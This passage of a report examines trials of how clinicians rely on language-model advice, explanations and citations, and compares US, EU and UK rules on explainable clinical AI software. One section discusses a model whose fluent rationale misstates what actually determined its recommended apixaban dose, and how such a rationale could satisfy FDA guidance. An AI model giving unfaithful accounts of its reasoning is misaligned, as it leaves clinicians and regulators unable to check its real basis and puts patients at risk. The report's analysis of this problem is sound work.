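| Followed a right diagnosis, explanation incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
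| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without advice. It also did 7.2 points better than the group given the standard answer, though the 95% interval was 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

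The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this conclusion when compared with the standard answer, because radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with either format. The 30.4% also comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 was right on the other 16. The clearest result is that the list of five performed badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

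Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning also followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right. If they had checked the reasoning closely, a wrong explanation should have made them more hesitant. However, they may have recognised the diagnosis from the scans. The researchers didn't ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so they counted radiologists who independently agreed with GPT-4 as having followed it.

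The step-by-step group also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case in that format than in the standard one. Each case counts for five points of accuracy, and radiologists matched GPT-4's diagnosis about 92% of the time when it was right, so the extra case could account for up to 4.6 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this partly by running a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer.

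They then kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. As they point out, this restriction removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so this second check provides little evidence on whether radiologists catch its errors.

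The standard answer also included some explanation. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for step-by-step reasoning. In the published example, a woman has a mass in her blind right eye and tumours in her liver. The standard answer mentions both findings before giving a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The trial therefore mostly compared short explanations with long ones.

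This version of GPT-4 dates from February 2024 and is now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but clinicians may catch a smaller share of them, because errors that are rare and well argued could be harder to notice than GPT-4's.

### When clinicians receive faulty advice

Earlier trials showed that wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when it comes with an explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one of them, a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, before most clinicians used language models. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

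In a randomised trial first released in 2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave language-model advice to physicians trained in AI literacy. Despite this training, physicians who saw deliberately flawed recommendations made less accurate diagnoses than those who saw correct ones. General training in the weaknesses of these models is therefore not enough protection. However, the trial did not compare advice with and without reasons.

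*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) varied the explanations that accompanied a model's suggestions. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were generally not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestion appeared alone, with a heatmap of the image, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers selected the cases so that the suggestions were right 70% of the time.

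Overall, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The most misleading explanations were relatively accurate ones attached to wrong suggestions, with which participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong finding than if they had seen no explanation.

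In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but radiologists had rated its explanations highly for correctness. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. Explanations can therefore make errors easier or harder to notice, depending partly on whether the explanations are also wrong.

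Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. About 78% ranked them first or second of the four formats. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Kayser and colleagues used a small model trained on sentences from radiology reports, so the size of these effects may differ for current language models.

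### Citations can make wrong advice more convincing

A citation gives the clinician something to check, but it can also make an answer look more reliable. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

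Because the physicians answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could identify when it changed their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

| | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
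| Judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they found no support. The groups are small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance.

The association between seeing support in a citation and switching answers doesn't prove that the citations caused the switch, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how supportive the citations were. Physicians who already doubted their own answer might be more likely both to see support in a source and to switch. A trial could test whether the citations caused the switch by showing physicians the same wrong answer with different sources or with none.

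Citation support was still a useful sign of whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which at least two of them found a supportive source and on 65.8% of the others. These percentages imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had apparent support. A doctor who rejected every unsupported answer would have avoided the other 13 errors, but would also have rejected 25 of CORA's 168 right answers.

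Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge the sources, so their study can't show how often doctors do this by choice. None of the trials described here reports how often clinicians open citations during ordinary work. A product's vendor could measure this from its click records. A high rate would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that clinicians catch errors, since the physicians lost the 15 right answers even after assessing the sources.

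### Good advice that clinicians don't use

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from correct advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 100 cases from ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how far their benefits outweighed their harms.

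Following an AI system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The specialised clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so following the advice was generally much safer.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the model didn't recommend. An explanation does little to help clinicians catch these, because it gives reasons only for the actions the model recommended. The omission rate may be somewhat too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

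In the trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better when AI was available, but many physicians made little use of it. Those who used it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case.

Physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own answers. This pattern fits an earlier randomised trial, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.

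It isn't clear why physicians left the recommendations out. Some may have missed them in a long reply, while others may have disagreed with them or thought them too obvious to write down. Wu and colleagues didn't evaluate citations or compare answers with and without reasons, so their trial can't show whether better explanations would have persuaded physicians to use more of the good advice.

### Do clinicians' ratings measure verifiability?

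Asking clinicians to rate answers is easier than testing whether they catch errors. Two studies from June 2026 asked clinicians for ratings and reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence.

The first study, a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues titled *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 1,000 benchmark questions. The general models scored higher, but no physician had checked the answers. According to the *Peer Review File* for the later *Nature Medicine* article, a reviewer also objected that OpenAI had developed half of the benchmark, the model that graded it and one of the top-scoring models.

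The researchers then added a blinded evaluation by physicians. The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), also used blinded physicians and real questions.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that clinicians had asked a GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group | 620 that physicians had asked OpenEvidence |
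| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
| Result | General models 3.52–3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24, UpToDate 3.17 | OpenEvidence ahead on all five criteria |

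Feng and colleagues report each system's margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's margin ranged from 24.7 percentage points for accuracy to 38.8 for source quality.

In both studies, the questions came from users of the type of system that won. This may have favoured the winner, since clinicians probably take different questions to different tools. But OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points for accuracy on questions from HealthBench, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different versions of the models, and scoring answers one at a time may favour different qualities than comparing them in pairs does.

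Both results raise questions about competing interests. OpenEvidence alleged that the NYU Langone researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and hadn't disclosed this. It called on *Nature Medicine* to retract the article. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. OpenEvidence had a commercial reason to object, but that doesn't show whether its allegation is true.

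No researcher in the second study is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, though by a smaller margin (22.6 points for accuracy, compared with 33.8 among account holders), so familiarity explains at most part of the result.

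Neither study shows whether clinicians could verify the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues didn't assess citation quality. Feng and colleagues asked which answer was easier to verify and which had more authoritative sources, but the physicians in their main analysis saw the text without its citations. The researchers hid the citations because they might have revealed which system wrote an answer.

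The text could still name a source. In a published example about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, both answers refer to guidance from the same professional society. Physicians could therefore judge whether an answer sounded well sourced, but not whether its sources supported it. The model judges in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* had a similar limitation until researchers specified which citations were real.

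Physicians also disagreed about which answers were easier to verify. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0% means agreement no better than chance, and 100% means perfect agreement. Feng and colleagues used a version that counts larger disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 9% for verifiability and between 23% and 38% for the other criteria.

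They also report that raters agreed at least 74% of the time on every criterion, but this counts ratings within one step of each other on a five-step scale as agreement. Two people choosing steps at random would agree 52% of the time by this measure, and more often if both favoured the middle.

A kappa of 9% means that one physician's rating of a pair of answers is little help in predicting another's. Inconsistent ratings can still favor one side on average, and OpenEvidence's average lead of 26.2 points for verifiability is too large to be chance. The physicians may have preferred its answers in general and let that preference affect their ratings on every criterion.

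Among the physicians who saw citations, OpenEvidence's lead for verifiability rose to 59.7 points. Its references may well be easier to check, but some physicians may also have recognised its citation style. Physicians were asked for an impression and didn't have to open a source. Half of all ratings took 127 seconds or less, which is little time to read two answers and compare them on five criteria, let alone check their sources.

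A more direct test would include a known unsupported claim in some answers, then record whether physicians find it and how long they take.

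## What must an explanation show under US rules?

US law treats a clinician's ability to check a recommendation as a reason to regulate the software less. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device, and many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision support out of that definition. To qualify, the developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

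1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

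The fourth criterion makes the explanation part of the legal case for not regulating the software, because the FDA doesn't have to evaluate the product if clinicians can judge each recommendation themselves. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends, so it doesn't depend on how often clinicians review the basis for recommendations in practice.

### What counts as the basis

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of the law. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, so "should" marks a recommendation, and a developer can meet the fourth criterion in another way. The table lists the information the FDA recommends giving clinicians, with examples of what an apixaban assistant might show.

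| What the FDA recommends | Example for an apixaban assistant |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | Dosing for adults with atrial fibrillation, for prescribers, not for emergencies |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | Age, current weight and latest creatinine, with dates |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation | A language model reads the current label and writes the advice; how often it gave the right dose in tests, and for which patients it did worse |
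| What is known and unknown about this patient | "No weight recorded since 2024" |

These recommendations apply no matter how complex the software is, even if the method is proprietary. The FDA also wants clinicians to have access to the sources, with a date or version, and to see how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the chart to a guideline's criteria. It advises developers to put the most important information first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded. Some developers may need to run usability tests to check whether their design meets the fourth criterion.

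Two of the FDA's examples describe software that fails only that criterion. The first recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly described its purpose and users. It is still a device because clinicians can't tell which inputs it considers, whether its data represent their patients, or which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. The second ranks treatments for depression using a database of studies. It fails because clinicians can't open the full study reports and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

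This standard would be hard for a language-model product to meet in full. A company that builds on another firm's model often doesn't know what text the model was trained on, so it can't describe all the data behind the advice. It could describe the documents the model retrieves, but models also answer from their training. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, GPT-4.1 usually gave the correct answer even when the researchers put a false statement in its evidence.

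The guidance doesn't address this problem. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method a developer might summarise, and doesn't discuss generative AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the FDA didn't address.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the third criterion, the FDA distinguishes recommendations from directives. Software that gives a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation can qualify for the exemption, but software that gives one specific treatment does not. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This enforcement discretion is weaker protection than the exemption, because the FDA can change its enforcement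 policy without a change in the law.

The CITI Program, which trains researchers, welcomes the change because it gives developers less reason to add options just to make a list. A trial by Spitzer and colleagues supports the concern about such lists, since radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses.

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency's 2022 guidance addressed urgency under the third criterion instead. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach hasn't changed and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". An article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

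The FDA's examples roughly show where it intends to enforce device requirements. It doesn't intend to enforce them for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it does for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it doesn't intend to enforce them for software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it does for software that chooses one for acute pain after an injury.

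The reason for this boundary is automation bias. The FDA says this bias leads to two errors, following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It also argues that urgency makes over-reliance worse, which is plausible, but extra time doesn't remove the problem. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up correct answers even after assessing the sources for a wrong one.

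The boundary also depends on the intended use. A developer can state that its product is not for emergencies, but an emergency physician may still use it in one.

### When an apixaban assistant becomes a device

An assistant that reads the 82-year-old patient's age, weight and creatinine from the chart and recommends 2.5 mg under the US label would probably stay outside device regulation. In a close example from the FDA, the exempt software recommends how to use a drug for a disease in the patient's record, consistent with the drug's current label. The FDA adds that such software should prominently display its source, stay up to date and give users a way to reach the latest version. Recommending a single dose shouldn't be a problem, because the label allows only one for this patient.

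The 70-year-old with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL is a harder case because the US, EU and Australian documents differ for this patient. An American developer could argue that, given the US label, only one option is clinically appropriate, but a kidney specialist might disagree. Listing the options with their sources would be safer for the developer and more useful to the doctor.

Fairly small changes to the assistant could turn it into a device:

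| Change | Likely reason for device status |
|---|---|
| It diagnoses atrial fibrillation from the heart tracing | It analyses a pattern (criterion 1), whereas reading a doctor's written report of the tracing is allowed |
| It gives the dose directly to the patient | Its user is not a health care professional (criterion 3) |
| It changes the prescription without asking | It replaces the clinician's judgement (criterion 3) |
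| It recommends how to reverse apixaban in a patient who is bleeding into the brain | The decision is time-critical (criterion 4) |
| It shows a dose without the patient's data or the rule | The clinician has nothing to review (criterion 4) |

The FDA gives an example similar to the case of the bleeding patient. Software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and recommends the antidote is a device.

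The FDA's position on repeated laboratory results is less clear. It treats a series of troponin readings over 24 hours, used to estimate the size of a heart attack, as a pattern. But it lists software that interprets daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids as exempt. Creatinine is one of those daily tests, so an assistant that tracks it from day to day would probably still be exempt.

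The last change in the table is the easiest to reverse, because developers can use a language model to write a rationale for any dose with little effort. The fourth criterion therefore gives them a strong reason to add explanations. The meaning of "basis" determines whether it also gives them a reason to make those explanations true.

### Could a fluent but unfaithful rationale pass?

The basis of a recommendation can mean what produced it or what justifies it. These are the same for hand-written rules, but a language model can produce a recommended dose in one way and justify it in another.

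The guidance supports both readings. The mammogram software fails partly because clinicians can't see which variables influenced its recommendations, and they still couldn't if its rationale named the wrong variables. But most of the FDA's advice, such as identifying guidelines and making studies available, concerns justification. The examples that fail all involve missing information, and none involves software that gives fluent but false reasons.

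| Property | Closest recommendation in the guidance | What the FDA doesn't ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Show the key variables that influenced the recommendation | A test of whether changing them changes the advice |
| Stable | Describe validation results and limitations | Results for repeated or reworded questions |
| Supported by sources | Identify the sources and make them available | A check that each source supports the claim attached to it |
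| Applicable | Match the patient's data to the criteria and show what is missing | A check that the match is correct |

An unfaithful rationale could therefore satisfy the guidance in practice. Even the model that halves the apixaban dose for anyone over 80 could pass by quoting the label when a patient meets the age and weight criteria. The product would then show the right inputs, the current label and a correct match between them.

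When the same model wrongly halves the dose for a patient who meets only the age criterion, a clinician can see the error if the product displays the whole rule beside the patient's data. If the model writes only a persuasive sentence about age and frailty, the clinician must already know the rule to spot the error.

A strict reading of the law would deny this product the exemption, because a false account of what influenced the advice doesn't let anyone review its real basis. That reading is reasonable but hard to enforce, because the developer first judges whether its software meets the criteria, and exempt software doesn't go through FDA review before sale. A regulator who saw only the explanations also couldn't tell which were faithful.

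The guidance has the same weakness on citations and consistency. It recommends accepted sources and a description of validation, which should discourage the worst products. But a developer could follow every recommendation without measuring how often the product cites a real guideline that doesn't support its claim, or gives different reasons when a doctor asks the same question again.

### The case for the FDA's approach

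Congress wrote the four criteria, so the FDA can't add a fifth that requires faithful explanations. However, the law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services return a software function to device regulation, after notice and a period for comment, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Concentrating on justification also makes clinical sense, because a clinician who can check sufficient reasons for an answer has little need to know how the model reached it. The FDA's recommendations encourage developers to show such reasons. A display that matched the patient to all three apixaban criteria would help a doctor more than a faithful report that a colleague's remark had influenced the model's answer, though the report would be useful to the hospital.

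A faithfulness requirement would also need a reliable test. A test that deletes cited facts one at a time can give a model that uses the right dosing rule a worse score than one that uses a dangerous shortcut. If the FDA required that test, developers might improve their scores without improving their products.

Stricter review would delay useful tools as well as bad ones. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January guidance as part of an effort to get digital products to market faster. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that following AI recommendations directly was generally much safer than doing nothing. But the realistic alternative is a physician working without the tool, so their comparison doesn't show how much harm a delay would cause.

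These arguments work best for drug doses and other questions with a published rule. They are much weaker for diagnosis, where a rationale can list real findings but omit the one that matters. In its examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, the FDA assumes that clinicians have enough time and training to understand the evidence. That assumption is doubtful for clinicians working outside their own field, who ask many of the questions OpenEvidence receives.

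### Language-model products in late 2026

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Any language-model assistant that clinicians were using by then therefore lacked FDA authorisation as a generative AI device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the same publication that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

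Some tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports are moving towards FDA review with breakthrough designation, which gives their developers closer contact with the agency's reviewers. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance of software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. But that software finds and locates abnormalities in images, so its clearance is little help in predicting how the FDA would judge a written rationale.

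On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper proposes assessing risk on two scales: how far the software acts by itself, from giving information to taking action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An apixaban assistant that only suggests a dose would be low on the first scale, but a wrong dose could still cause a fatal bleed.

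The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, a question that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls critically important for many developers. The FDA stresses on its page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper isn't draft guidance and proposes no change of policy.

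For devices, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how the medical profession evaluates physicians, with exams, supervision and public reporting. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Companies that supply foundation models could voluntarily file confidential information about them, which would help with the problem of unknown training data. This approach relies mainly on measured performance, whereas for exempt software the clinician's review of the explanation replaces a regulator's review of performance.

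The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the framework. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed several years later.

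### The repeal of the source-attribute rules

A separate set of federal rules covers electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified systems that offer predictive tools have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed in validation. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

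The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include language models. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* concludes that language models would probably qualify if the developer of a certified system supplied them to support decisions. The rules wouldn't have covered a chatbot that a doctor opened separately on a phone.

Source attributes describe a tool as a whole. The rules on them made developers disclose much of what the FDA only recommends disclosing, including the data behind the tool and its validation results. They never required the reasons for an individual answer to be faithful, stable or supported.

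ONC repealed these requirements in its HTI-5 final rule, released on 26 October 2026. The repeal takes effect on 28 December. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the original proposal would have removed 34. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists among the repealed provisions the display of source attributes, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date.

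ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the information are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

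ONC's first argument justifies not showing a busy doctor 31 items, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from a hospital committee that has weeks to evaluate a product. The appeal to the FDA is also weak, because many of these tools fall outside its device review. The FDA leaves them to the clinician's judgement, while ONC has removed the requirement to supply information that would help a hospital decide whether its clinicians can rely on them. The nondiscrimination rule still applies, but it addresses unequal treatment of patients, not whether a model's stated reasons are true. From 28 December, a hospital that wants a developer's validation results or training-data description will generally have to ask for them in its contract.

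## What do European, British and international bodies ask for?

EU law has no exemption like the American one for software that lets clinicians review the basis of its advice. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice applied an older but similar definition to a Philips prescribing system. It ruled that software is a device when it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. An apixaban assistant that reads the patient's chart would therefore be a device in the EU, even if it clearly displays the drug's label beside the patient's data.

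A general chatbot can fall outside the regulation if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even if doctors consult it every day. Official guidance also excludes software that only performs a simple search. Products that search the literature and write an answer are harder to classify, because they do more than search but a doctor's question may not concern an individual patient.

### What the EU's device rules require

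The regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold. A wrong dose of apixaban can cause a fatal bleed, so on a literal reading the assistant belongs in class III. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software, which could put the assistant in a lower class.

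The manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. It must also design software to be repeatable and reliable, which is relevant to a model that recommends a different dose when a doctor repeats the same question. The regulation does not require the software to give reasons for its output.

If the software does give reasons, Article 7 limits how the manufacturer can describe them. It prohibits misleading claims, including claims that a device has a property it lacks. A vendor that advertises a written rationale as "how the model reached its answer" would arguably break this rule if the rationale were unfaithful. This argument wouldn't apply to a vendor that promises only "supporting information".

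### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI-enabled medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, so only some self-certified devices, such as certain Class I products, may be exempt, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Three articles of the Act concern explanations.

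Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

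The phrase "where applicable" could allow a system that explains little. The article also doesn't specify whether interpreting a dose means knowing what justifies it or what produced it. A developer might comply by stating in the instructions that the model writes its rationale separately from the dose and that the rationale may not reflect what determined the dose. This disclosure would be honest, and a hospital would at least know not to use the rationale as evidence in an audit.

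Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough. In a study by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, physicians trained in AI literacy still made worse diagnoses when they received flawed advice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but not most clinical decision support. If a hospital gave a patient low priority on a triage system's advice, the patient could ask why. The hospital would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it could do so without knowing what determined the model's output.

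EU data protection law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that people subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. That rule doesn't normally cover a decision a doctor makes after considering a model's advice.

### What applies in December 2026

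Hospitals can't yet rely on Articles 13 and 14. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates and explains that the delay was partly to let companies have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

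| Rules | Relevance to explanations | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Evidence of performance, no misleading claims | In force since May 2021 |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Documentation for companies that build on a model, and a public summary of its training content | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market |
| AI Act high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | Interpretable output and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
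| AI Act high-risk duties for medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 depends on the same classification of Annex III systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models already let a company that builds a clinical product on another firm's model obtain some information about that model.

Medical devices must still meet the AI requirements, but from a later date. Industry associations wanted manufacturers to meet these requirements through the device regulation alone, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. The change was rejected in the final agreement, so the two sets of rules will apply in parallel, as Taylor Wessing explains.

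The European Commission's health department has separately proposed taking medical devices out of the high-risk framework unless the Commission later brings them back in. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the Omnibus passed, describes the proposal as still under negotiation. If it is adopted, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to most clinical decision support.

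### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

In late April 2026, OpenEvidence withdrew its service from the EU and the UK. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* credits the 28 April news to the health technology site HIStalk and describes the company's on-screen notice. The Spanish-language post *OpenEvidence* reproduces the notice, which attributes the withdrawal to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about the treatment of AI systems and cites the AI Act "among other rules".

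The notice doesn't identify a requirement that OpenEvidence couldn't meet. The AI Act's high-risk duties weren't yet in force, and the Act isn't law in the UK. Device rules may have been the more immediate obstacle, because a product that stays unregulated in the United States on the grounds that clinicians review its output can't use that argument in the EU. But the company hasn't given this as its reason, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about how burdensome European rules on explanations would be.

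### Britain's tests of real products

Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which don't mention explainability. Many developers declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest risk class. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the resulting lack of information about risks and benefits as one of the problems. The same apixaban assistant might therefore need assessment by a notified body in France but only its maker's declaration in England.

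The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using its AI Airlock to test how well these rules suit AI. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which companies test products with advice from the regulator and other experts. Four products completed the pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. The results are in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

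SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines and selected drug information. Its developer, AutoMedica, compared it with ChatGPT-4o, which had no such sources. Doctors evaluated the answers without being told which system produced them.

| | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Early version: invented or false content | 0 of 413 (0%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Early version: no answer | 35 of 413 (8.5%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
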